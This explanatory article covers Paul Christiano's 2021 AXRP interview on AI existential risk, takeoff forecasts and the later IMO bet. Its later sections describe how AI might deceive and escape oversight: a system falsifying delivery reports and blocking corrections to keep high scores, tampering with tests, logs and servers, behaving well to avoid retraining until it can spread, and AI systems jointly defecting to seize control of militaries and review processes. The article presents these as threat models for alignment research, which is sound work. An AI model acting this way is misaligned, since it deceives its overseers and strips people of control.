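# Paul Christiano's 2021 AXRP interview on AI existential risk

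## The interview and where Christiano stood in the debate

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who use them intend. In a long interview that AXRP (2021) released on 2 December of that year, he explained why he thought advanced AI could permanently damage humanity's future, how this might happen and what research might prevent it. AXRP is the AI X-risk Research Podcast, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Daniel Filan launched the series in December 2020 to talk with researchers about their papers. At the time of the interview, he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic research group.

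Filan first asked what an AI catastrophe would look like, then when AI might overtake human work, why a system might end up with bad motives, and what the response to COVID-19 suggested about humanity's ability to handle new problems. Much of the second half is a technical discussion of Christiano's own research. They recorded the conversation some time before its release, without knowing when it would come out, and the closest they came to dating it was Filan's joke that they had placed themselves in "infrastructure week". The episode came out about a year before ChatGPT, so Christiano's remarks about current systems refer to models from 2021 or earlier.

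Christiano trained in theoretical computer science and finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017. He then joined OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team. There he did some of the founding work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge examples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and engineers train the system to behave in ways the second model predicts people will rate highly. By 2021 he had left to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, he said he left mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He told Filan that after years of mostly writing code he now stared at whiteboards.

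Christiano later evaluated advanced models for the American government at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term".

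### Existential risk, intent alignment and takeover

Filan offered the common definition of an existential risk: a risk of extinction, or of something that would limit humanity's possibilities about as drastically. Christiano broadly accepted it but didn't draw a sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. He preferred to ask what fraction of humanity's potential we should expect to lose. On that measure, a certain loss of a tenth counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. His estimate that a failure of alignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse is an expected loss of this kind, not a probability of extinction.

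Christiano used "alignment" to mean intent alignment, in which an AI system is trying to do what its operators want it to do. A system that is trying can misunderstand the finer points of their wishes, or fail at a task, and still be aligned. He deliberately set a low bar, saying "I mostly want an AI that's not actively killing all humans" or forcing them into a position where they have no influence.

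Filan asked whether a neural network can try to do anything. It is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody has shown that it divides neatly into beliefs and desires. Christiano agreed that "intent" was shorthand. What he wanted to rule out was optimisation towards a bad end, and he gave that a fairly exact meaning. Suppose a computer outputs a single bit, and an observer does not know whether 0 or 1 is more likely to lead to human extinction. Let D be the claim that 1 is the more dangerous value. The bit is optimised for extinction, from this observer's point of view, if learning that the computer chose 1 makes D more credible:

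P(D | the output is 1) > P(D).

The definition is subjective, and Christiano accepted that two people with different background knowledge could disagree about whether a system is optimising for something and both be right. Filan objected that if an observer is already certain that whatever the system does will end in disaster, the output no longer changes any probability, so the system seems to pass the test. Christiano answered that the designer does not know how the disaster would come about. A designer may be confident that a program will send harmful packets of data over the internet without knowing which packets it will send or which would be harmful. This answer seems to describe the worry correctly, but the formal definition still needs repair, and Christiano himself said that the definition had plenty of rough edges.

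He feared that misalignment could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems end up deciding the course of the future against human wishes, whether or not people die. In his stock example, an AI wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, humanity wants human flourishing, and the future is some compromise between the two. If the AI systems are much more competent than people, the compromise may be nearly all paperclips, even without any malice towards humans.

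### Between MIRI and the AI companies

Near the end of the interview, Filan asked Christiano how his views differed from those of other people who already took the danger seriously. Christiano placed himself between two groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, was very pessimistic about aligning anything that looks like contemporary deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind modern AI. Researchers at the AI companies tended to think it would be really surprising if a system trained with existing techniques turned out to be trying to kill anyone. Some of them thought the problem was fairly easy and mainly feared that developers would get the basics wrong. Others thought nobody yet knew where the difficulty lay and wanted to be ready to collect good data as early as possible.

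Christiano disagreed with MIRI mainly over whether an AI's knowledge can be separated from its goals. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step until its outputs score well, might produce a system that knows a great deal about the world and uses that knowledge to pursue a goal nobody chose. Christiano hoped to modify the procedure so that it would produce the knowledge without such a goal.

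He illustrated this with an admittedly unrealistic machine. It starts with a stock of facts, applies rules of inference to derive new ones, and finally looks for an action for which it has derived "this action leads to the reward button being pushed". Only the last step involves a goal, so developers could keep the facts and rules but replace that step with one that translates what the machine has derived into plain language. A person can supervise each step, because someone who has seen the facts available after n − 1 steps can judge a proposed fact at step n much more easily than someone starting from nothing. Developers could then use the machine's answers to work out which actions lead to a world that humans consider good, and train another AI to choose those actions.

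As Christiano described it, MIRI thinks this cannot work in general. In its view, there is some core to being a fast, smart agent in the world, and it makes no sense to talk about a mind becoming smart except in the service of a goal. Many conventional machine-learning researchers find that odd and ask why anyone would build an agent instead of something that helps people understand the world. Christiano was closer to those researchers on what is possible, but closer to MIRI on how hard it would be. He was reconstructing MIRI's case, and a few months earlier he had remarked that some of its views on why machine learning would produce goal-directed behaviour were hard to articulate and not well written up.

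Christiano himself worried about a different obstacle, which was that a network might represent the world in terms foreign to people, such as atoms bouncing around. Such a system could search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but if asked to make people happy, it would have no native concept of happiness to search with. Training it on human labels does not obviously help, because it may learn to predict when a human would say "there is a cat" instead of learning to report whether there is one. Optimising hard against such answers could produce happy faces in front of a camera, whatever is happening outside the frame. Christiano had spent the previous three to six months mostly on this case and did not claim to have solved it.

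The same worry divided him from the company researchers, who expected humans to remain able to follow AI reasoning. They thought AI systems would work fast and somewhat exceed human ability, but that people could still look at a proposed action and predict its consequences fairly well. Even a system that acted only to look good to its supervisors could then be very useful. Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought fast reasoning that humans can follow was very powerful, and said he believed this more than most people did. But he could also imagine systems that reason in thoroughly alien ways, and as a theorist he spent his time on cases where humans can't follow the reasoning.

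An everyday example of the problem is an AI that writes someone's emails. A user who judges each draft before it goes out may know far less about which one will get a reply than an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails. The user can instead wait and judge by the reply, or by the state of the friendship three years later. Waiting makes the judgement easier but gives the system more room to manipulate the evidence the user relies on. Neither way of judging is safe in every case, and nobody could settle in 2021 how often the unsafe cases would matter.

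Christiano's emphasis on competition set him apart from both groups. Filan brought up a test that Yudkowsky likes to use, in which a powerful AI has to copy a strawberry, identical cell by cell, without wild side effects. Christiano agreed that getting a very capable system simply to carry out a mundane request captures much of the problem, but he thought the example leaves out competition. He wanted aligned AI to do things as effectively as any other AI. He imagined a company whose system produces outputs that are unusually profitable and unusually likely to lead to doom, both for reasons the company does not understand. A careful company would decline to use them, but a less careful one would accept some yearly probability of disaster in return for the profit, and the people willing to make that trade would end up steering the world.

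MIRI had a less demanding goal. Its members wanted to find any one task that something like deep learning could do safely, using whatever resources that required, and then use the result to make the world secure. The more optimistic researchers at companies thought a safe system could be a little slower or dumber and still be acceptable, since people do not want to destroy the world and would hold off on deploying dangerous ones. That is a prediction about firms and governments, which no technical result could confirm. Christiano also warned against treating every difference as a dispute over facts. He worked on theory partly because he was a theorist, and was glad to have other people doing other things.

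### A 50-50 chance of an algorithm

Christiano was hopeful about his own research despite his worries. He would invent a story in which an AI ends up killing everyone despite the best existing methods, strip it down to its simplest parts, design a training method that avoids that disaster, and then look for a new story in which that method fails. He expected to end up with a method for which nobody could tell such a story, and which performed as well as ordinary deep learning. He put "a 50-50 chance or something" on the existence of a nice algorithm like this. He had given the same odds in the spring, when he called this perhaps his biggest disagreement with the people around him. He summed up their view as "sure doesn't sound like that's going to happen", but said they encouraged him to try anyway.

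Christiano's 50-50 estimate was for whether the algorithm exists, and his odds that humanity survives could be higher or lower. Even if the algorithm exists, developers still have to use it. MIRI's second objection was that they would not, because complex projects fail the first time and somebody would build an easier and more dangerous system first. Christiano, too, thought there was a reasonable chance that people would fail by doing a poor job under pressure, even if alignment turned out not to be very hard. If there is no such algorithm, he thought it fairly plausible that existing best practice would be enough in the hands of a competent team that cared, or would at least last until AI systems could take over alignment research.

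Christiano told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know whether the theoretical work was going anywhere, and could wind it down if it was not. He continued the work, and in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he discussed a new proof system meant to explain why models behave as they do. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, by November 2026 Christiano thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That estimate concerns how far current methods would work on systems well beyond human ability, while his similar-sounding 2021 estimate concerned whether a good method could be found on paper at all. MIRI has not softened its position. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like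 present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

### Many powerful actors

Filan also asked how Christiano's views compared with *Superintelligence*, the influential 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A central idea in the book is the decisive strategic advantage. A developer has this advantage if, when it develops a technology, it is so far ahead of its economic and military competitors that it can impose its decisions and crush anyone who objects. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that a single firm or country would gain this advantage through AI.

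Christiano had doubted this even while Bostrom was writing, and the two had discussed it a fair amount. He thought the great majority of possible outcomes involve many actors with considerable power, and he found it strange that the book gave such outcomes only one chapter. Christiano remembered Bostrom wondering whether to cut even that chapter because there was so little to say. They disagreed because they had different expectations about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected years to pass between the first economically important AI and AI that far surpasses humans, which would give rivals time to keep up.

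Christiano distinguished the book's arguments from what he called its vibe. He found the arguments mild and mostly unobjectionable, but thought the vibe leaned towards one project winning everything. Filan, who had reread much of the book the year before, added that Bostrom often warned readers not to take the space he gave a scenario as a measure of its likelihood. Christiano, who had not read it for a long time, joked about his own false claims but still thought Bostrom saw a decisive advantage as more likely than Christiano did.

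Christiano placed MIRI at the sudden-upheaval end of a scale that ran to business as usual, *Superintelligence* a step in from there, and himself many steps closer to the ordinary view, though "still a long way" from it. He thought the wider AI safety community had been moving in his direction since 2014, towards expecting giant, expensive projects and a more gradual build-up. He said Yudkowsky would explain the shift by saying that people like comfortable stories. Christiano preferred to think that some hidden assumptions had come to light and that newcomers had brought more normal views. But he did not think that having many powerful actors made the world safe in itself, because he expected most of them to hand their work, and by default their armies, to AI systems.

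## How fast he expected AI to overtake human work

Christiano gave Filan two separate forecasts about the speed of AI. His timeline was when he expected AI to first make people far more productive. His view of takeoff was how long it would then take to reach AI that makes human labour obsolete. The first forecast doesn't determine the second, since someone might expect a forty-year wait followed by a takeoff lasting a month, or a start next year followed by decades of gradual change.

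Christiano was very unsure of the timeline. In 2021 he saw a 5% or 10% chance that within ten years (by 2031) AI would greatly speed up most of what people do and then take over most jobs. He put the chance at about 25% within 20 years (by 2041) and 50% within 40 (by 2061). He defined the milestone loosely, describing it at one point as people getting twice as much done and at another as the economy growing several times faster than it was in 2021.

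Christiano was more confident about the speed of takeoff. His best guess was that it would take one to five years, for example three, to go from AI that has doubled human productivity to AI that has made humans obsolete. Later in the conversation he spoke of one to two years, so the range is approximate. These estimates were long by the standards of people who worried about alignment, though most people would find them startlingly short. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of the same transition taking only a month.

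### Why years and not decades

Christiano estimated that the price of getting a given result from AI halves in something like a year. In 2021 this hardly mattered to the economy. For example, running the neural networks is a small part of the cost of a self-driving car, so running twice as many for the same money adds little to output. Once AI systems can substitute for researchers and other workers, halving the cost of AI is more like doubling the workforce. Output would not double, because other things would run short, but Christiano did not see enough bottlenecks to prevent very large effects.

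He called the yearly figure rough. It referred to the computation needed for a fixed task, which he thought fell by about half each year in machine learning, as it had in computer chess and Go before deep learning. He treated spending separately. Companies were doubling their spending on the largest training runs a couple of times a year, and he attributed more than half of the recent visible progress, perhaps two thirds, to scaling up. He did not expect that scaling to continue until AI was doing most of the work. The number of researchers was also growing fast, and he doubted that it could grow much more than another thousandfold. His best guess was therefore that progress would be a little slower later on. However, developers can use the computation they save for bigger models as well as for more copies, and his vague rule of thumb was that doubling the size of a brain was as useful as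 quadrupling the number of people.

More AI workers also produce more ideas, some of which improve AI. The improved AI then does more work, so each doubling of world output can come faster than the last. Filan pointed out that the ordinary economy has a similar loop, since richer societies have supported more people with more ideas, yet it doesn't appear to be growing explosively. Christiano, who called himself more hobbyist than expert on this subject, answered that growth did accelerate for most of history. Human output once took 10,000 or 100,000 years to double and now takes about 20.

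Christiano gave two reasons why the acceleration stopped in the 20th century. People no longer turned extra output into extra children, and the world began to change on roughly the time scale of a human life, which is about as fast as people can raise and train their successors. Neither limit applies to software that a company can copy. This explanation is plausible but not established. He granted that the data on the long acceleration are not very good and claimed only that they fit his account.

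Growth could bend sharply even without the feedback loop. Suppose humans and AI are interchangeable, so that total output is simply the sum of what each produces. The human part grows a few percent a year and the AI part something like 100%. As an illustration, not a forecast, let human output start at 1 and grow 3% a year, and let AI output start at 0.01 and double every year. Total output after t years is then

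1.03^t + 0.01 × 2^t.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 1.17 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 1.48 | 15% |
| 7 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 2.51 | 37% |
| 8 | 1.27 | 2.56 | 3.83 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 10.24 | 11.58 | 80% |

AI output doubles at a steady rate throughout, with no breakthrough between years 3 and 8. It accounts for only 7% of total output in year 3 and overtakes human output in about year 7. By year 8, the economy is growing by 50% a year.

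Christiano called the assumption behind this model very unrealistic. If an AI can design a drug in an afternoon but people must still run the trials, the trials limit progress, and human and AI output can't simply be added together. The yearly doubling also depends on how much firms invest in research, and the model omits the feedback loop that would shorten later doublings. Christiano thought the curve would keep its basic shape despite such complications, but he gave little support for this. He is most likely to be wrong if human and AI work complement each other, because any essential tasks that still need people for decades would limit growth.

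### Foom and the "secret sauce"

Foom is the view that one AI project could improve itself and go from having little effect on the world to dominating it within weeks. Christiano set out the case for this view before disagreeing with it. AI systems might become good at improving AI before they become good at biology, factory work or flying drones. They could then go through many generations of improvement inside one laboratory while people outside see almost nothing. In his caricature, by the time anyone deploys them, they are capable enough to plan to take over the world with the available machinery in 45 seconds. This scenario requires only that AI research be among the first things AI does really well, and companies have strong reasons to aim for that.

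Christiano objected to the numbers. Suppose human researchers working alone make AI twice as productive each year. When AI systems first match those researchers, they roughly double the research effort, so the next doubling might take six months rather than a week. By then, slightly weaker systems would already have been doing impressive things for a year or two, because AI that matches humans at computer science will probably match them in many other fields.

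Christiano expected this to happen in public view. Training has large economies of scale, so he imagined something like a $500 billion project at Google that made up a significant share of the economy, with competitors trying to steal the technology and the government treating it as a strategic asset. He conceded that such a project might well use its AI mainly to automate itself and the firms around it, since that is the work an AI laboratory understands best. He was also not sure that public attention to the project made him much less afraid.

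This reply has a gap because it fixes the length of only the first doubling after parity. If that doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months adds up to 12. Whether anything like that happens depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how much computing power the experiments need. Christiano's argument works well against an explosion that starts from a small, unnoticed project, but it applies much less to one that starts from a huge industry.

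Filan suggested that a sudden jump might also come from a "secret sauce" of intelligence, such as an ideal equation for reasoning with limited resources, which would put whoever found it far ahead. Christiano claimed no deep insight into whether such a core exists, but the proposed candidates did not persuade him. He relied on the usual pattern in research, where one overlooked trick very rarely makes a huge difference once many people have worked on a problem with billions of dollars behind them. An idea as useful as a tenfold increase in computing power would be an exceptional find, and such finds become rarer as a field matures. He thought a jump of this kind was more plausible in machine learning than in aircraft design, but still rare.

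Christiano expected AI progress to become more and more boring, made up of small, predictable steps. He said that periodic big wins, especially by small groups that got lucky or had an insight nobody else had, would make him more sympathetic to foom. AI's sudden success at Go did not change his view much, because he thought most of that jump probably came from a jump in effort.

### The 2018 test and Yudkowsky's answer

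Christiano (2018) had already made much of this case in *Takeoff speeds*, a post on his blog dated 24 February. He argued that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very intelligent AI before anyone builds the very intelligent one, and that the worse version would already transform the world. In another interview that year, he imagined AI with the abilities of a crow working in factories and warehouses and on building sites, perhaps a year before AI took over science from humans.

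He called his view "slow takeoff" and defined it as the prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by past standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 4% he recalled for the middle of the 20th century.

The illustration above passes this test. Total output more than doubles between years 3 and 7, and it never doubles within one year. According to a reply posted under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, if humans and AI are interchangeable, the line between slow and fast takeoff falls at roughly a tripling of AI output each year. At that rate, the first one-year doubling comes as AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, and the economy has slightly more than doubled over the four years before that. If AI output quadruples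 every year, the one-year doubling comes first. So whether takeoff is slow or fast can depend on whether AI output doubles or quadruples in a year, without any special breakthrough.

In a written discussion with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the post and rejected the inference that slightly worse technology has slightly smaller effects. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the design of a human brain but far less than a tenth of human influence on the world. Christiano had already responded to this argument in the post, writing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will select AI for it. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless because their intelligence is not general, and that a fairly small change to the brain's design was evidently enough to produce general intelligence.

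He also objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. Regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI from noticeably raising output, and he expected growth to continue at about its usual rate until the world ended abruptly. This seems the stronger of his two objections. An AI that a company uses only inside its own laboratory could become dangerous without adding noticeably to any country's GDP, so takeoff could fail Christiano's test even if AI had improved step by step.

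### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a question on which their views implied different odds and that would resolve in time. In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school pupils. Christiano set out the terms in a later post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance to an AI winning a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

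The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit (log₂(0.92/0.84)).

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI tested its model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and said it had used only general-purpose techniques. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

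He had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the economy by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would raise them somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, because four correct answers are sometimes enough for gold, and over four contests one was fairly likely to be quite easy for a machine.

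The result of the bet is stronger evidence against his timeline, and against his confidence that he could predict a few years ahead, than against his reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff. He wrote at the time that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. His claims about smooth progress concern crowded, economically important fields, whereas automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate.

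A bet on economic growth would have come closer to the real disagreement. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet at 25% on whether automation would push economic growth above 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

### The forecasts of 2026

By September 2026 Christiano was describing a possible takeoff much faster than the one he had defended in 2021. In his statement on joining the OpenAI board, he wrote that fully automating AI research could easily take from several months to several years. After that, better algorithms would directly increase the number and quality of the automated researchers looking for further improvements. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns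 and limits on computing power. If so, the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He believed progress on that scale would produce superintelligence.

At the rate Christiano gave Filan, one halving of cost a year, the progress since the Transformer would amount to about nine halvings. Fitting those into six months would mean one roughly every 20 days. This doesn't strictly contradict his 2021 comments, which were about when AI first matches human researchers. Full automation comes later, and his earlier reply left open how fast the later doublings would go. But the pace is now much closer to the month he attributed to Yudkowsky than to his own one to five years.

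In November he told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year on the current trajectory, if developers do not slow down. In 2021 he had given at most a 10% chance of a less demanding milestone within ten years. He was also arguing that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. A forecast that allowed for such a pause would presumably be lower.

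Others expected automated research on a similar schedule. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, but he based this estimate on public information.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which Fortune (2026) described as unusually detailed, reports on the use of AI in the company's own research. By mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated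 AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

If agents and people were interchangeable, as in the example with two exponentials, these hours would mean that OpenAI's research labour had quadrupled. OpenAI wrote that many of its staff felt agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but it did not claim a fourfold speed-up. It said overall progress probably would not keep pace with the figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and computing power is limited. Each researcher was running more experiments, but researchers also had far more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

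The measures therefore give different pictures of how much research has accelerated. Agent hours rose severalfold within months, but the figures on planning and intervention suggest that people still limited the pace. None of the measures shows how much algorithmic progress has sped up, which is what Christiano's six-month scenario depends on.

OpenAI's figures also show that the condition in his November forecast may be hard to meet. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total use for that kind of training hardly changed.

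## How he thought control would be lost

Christiano thought people would lose control of AI mainly by handing their work over to it. An employer can cope with one bad employee, but Christiano asked Filan to imagine about 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, or ten bad employees for every person. If those systems did nearly all the important thinking and had goals sharply at odds with what people want, society might still find ways to keep them in check. His best guess, though, was that the systems would achieve their goals because they so outnumbered people.

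Taking work back from AI systems would be hard because nobody else could do it as efficiently. Competition would put anyone who stopped using them alone at a disadvantage, and Christiano thought that getting everyone to stop together might be a very hard coordination problem. The systems could also resist. By the time people realised that things had gone badly, their AI employees might have gone beyond embezzling a little money and seized the means people could have used to replace them. By default, AI systems would also be running most of the militaries that mattered and would carry out any order to blow up a city.

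Christiano expected that by default the world "will gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less and less of what was going on. He did not picture a war between humans and machines. He compared humanity to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions to subordinates never produce results, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

The drift is peaceful only because Christiano did not expect people to push back very hard in the cases where humanity fails. If they tried to switch off systems that wanted to keep running, violent conflict could follow, or the systems could manipulate people into staying on the course the systems preferred. In most versions of the scenario, humans would be a tiny minority that the systems could crush fairly easily.

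Christiano explained in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on the same subject, that AI systems acting together could take over even in his optimistic futures. By then, AI would do most of the monitoring of other AI, as well as law enforcement and any fighting. Things go well if people wait to hand over that much power until they have good reason to believe the systems would not use it against them. The argument therefore depends on why a system trained to be useful would try to take over.

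### Two ways training could go wrong

To train a system with gradient descent, developers have to turn a task into a signal that measures whether the system did well. Many different motives can lead to high scores, and training does not determine which of them the system ends up with.

One possibility is that the AI comes to care about the marks it gets in training for their own sake. Christiano's example is an AI that runs warehouse logistics from a data centre. Reports on how well deliveries went go back to the data centre, and the developers use them in a training run, perhaps months later. An AI that wants good reports will usually do the same things as one that wants goods to arrive on time, but it can also get good reports by falsifying the delivery times.

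If it does this once and people find out, they correct the data and add an example that marks the tampering as very bad. The system could learn from this to concentrate on deliveries, or it could learn that if it tampers, it must never let anyone send a correction back to the data centre. Both lessons fit the example, because either would keep the system from getting that bad mark again. An AI that had learned to block corrections would behave well until it could control the incoming data permanently, and Christiano thought many such systems acting together could probably do that quite easily.

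In his talk, he ranked this kind of cheating by how thorough a check it would defeat. A system might flatter its human judges, write code that interferes with their tests, create false logs, or compromise a server so that nobody can work out what happened. Disempowering humanity is the extreme case. He thought people probably would not see systems progress steadily from the mildest forms to the most extreme. For a system that cares about its final score, any trick that people later discover and punish is a mistake, so a clever enough system might give up small-scale cheating altogether. Observers could not then tell whether it had become honest or was waiting for a chance to cheat on a larger scale.

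Christiano called the other possibility "radically more speculative". In it, training leaves the AI with some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and the AI gains most if future neural networks share that goal. Gradient descent alters networks that score badly, so the AI does what people want in order to stay as it is and to encourage developers to make more networks like it. It stops doing what people want once it has a better way to spread. Unlike an AI that aims for good marks, it doesn't care about the data arriving from the warehouse, so it can cut the connection, defend its data centre and look for more computers.

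Christiano thought a single misbehaving system would not be a catastrophe, because others would oppose it or alert people. He feared that many systems would defect at once, which he compared to a revolt or a coup. A system gains from joining a takeover only if the others join too, so they all behave well as long as each expects the others to side with humans.

A simple model shows how abrupt the switch could be. Let a system gain G if it joins a takeover that succeeds, and lose L if it joins one that fails. If p is the chance of success, joining pays when pG > (1 − p)L, which means

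p > L / (G + L).

If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 10%. Each system that joins raises p for the rest. A war or cyberattack that moved p from 8% to 12% could therefore lead all of them to join, even though none had changed its goals.

### Why repairs might hide the problem

Filan asked why people would not fix such systems while the failures were still small. Christiano expected that they would, and that the fixes would work. He imagined an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review but still does a lot of useful work, and thought an AI could do the same. If its developers review it every week and one week it gets a good score by fooling them, they notice the next week and from then on penalise anything that looks suspicious within a month. An AI that understands long-term consequences can see that such fraud will be discovered, so it stops. If it finds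 a trick that takes longer to discover, the developers can extend the review again, to three or five years.

Each extension of the review period deals with every problem people have seen so far. The remaining deceptions would outlast the longest review or leave people unable to carry one out. In the worst case, people can check on AI systems only through other AI systems that also act to get good reviews, and all of them find that the best plan is to take over the review process and give themselves perfect marks forever.

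Filan thought it would be obviously silly to adopt a fix that predictably leaves the worst outcome possible. Christiano answered that it might not look silly at the time, because the employee has never done anything bad and five years seems long enough to catch anything that matters. He said that whether a system could do something irreversible is a complicated empirical question, perhaps "even at the point when you're dead". Worried people might only be able to ask companies to give up valuable uses of AI, and each company could reply that someone worse would take its place.

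Christiano was not persuaded by arguments that misaligned systems would all hide perfectly, since some might settle for a small gain, the equivalent of an island in the Caribbean, instead of waiting for a chance at far more. But people would have to recognise a small failure as a warning about a larger one, and they might say they had already fixed it. In his talk, he guessed that people would not stop building language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family, though he said he would love to be wrong about that.

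The response to COVID-19 made him less confident that society would act well on such warnings. He rated it at about the 25th percentile of what he had expected. Despite huge disruption and the attention of many smart people, humanity had not shown any hidden competence. He also thought the pandemic should settle arguments about why people in the future wouldn't "just" take an obvious precaution. He now gave more weight to a scenario in which the situation with AI intensifies for a couple of years, many people are frightened and shouting, and the response still fails. The pandemic does show that widespread alarm is not enough to produce a good response, but it is limited evidence about a different kind of emergency. Christiano repeated a friend's comparison of it to an ink blot in which everyone sees the lesson they expected.

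### The 2019 essay and its critics

Much of this comes from *What failure looks like*, an essay that Christiano posted in March 2019. Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a machine to reduce reported crime, but police can also lower that figure by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. In this scenario, as AI gets better at hitting such targets, companies, police forces and legislatures increasingly work to improve the measurements, and people lose the ability to steer events by reasoning. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

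Part II is about influence-seeking, in which a system aims to keep or extend its own power. Such a system has reason to perform well in training, because developers deploy the systems that do. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. The systems make themselves useful until a war, natural disaster or similar shock leaves society unable to recover from many failures at once. Then they stop cooperating, and humanity goes "out with a bang".

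Most of this story also appears in the interview. The rich person whose instructions have no effect resembles the essay's investors, whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have changed the world, and its military leaders, who give an order and find it ignored. The ever longer performance review builds on Part I, where people keep improving their measurements until the job becomes too complicated for them. The cascade of defections comes from Part II.

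The main change is in how Christiano divided the problem. Part I had mostly described institutions chasing bad targets. In 2021 he described an individual AI that wants high scores, which already gives it a reason to seize control of its data. He also compared the likelihood of the two routes more sharply. In 2019 he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, whereas he told Filan that the corresponding route was much more speculative than score-seeking. He may have come to think influence-seeking was less likely, or that score-seeking was more likely.

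In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its wording hid the role of military force. He said readers could conclude that no robot armies seize control, although any effective army would be robotic by that stage. An article in Vox had described the first scenario as human irrelevance and taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him. He meant influence to include control of the military, and he accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

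Christiano still had reasons not to emphasize armies. Failure would probably come before machines could defeat a united humanity, so focusing on a war between the two would make unity look like a solution. He also expected developers to get the obvious things right. They could train AI to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and for a good while it would avoid killing anyone. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failures, in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent the crudest ones for a time. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. He is much more open about the takeover in the interview, where he describes AI-run militaries and an easily crushed minority.

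Other critics asked whether Part I is a separate danger, since bad targets do permanent damage only if people cannot change them later. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, listed five things that might prevent such changes: competition for short-term gains, companies' power over regulators, uncertainty about whether things are going badly, dependence on AI, and resistance by the AI systems. A critic replied that only power-seeking AI would make the problem permanent. People can fix a technology they depend on, as YouTube did when it changed a recommendation system that had maximised clicks.

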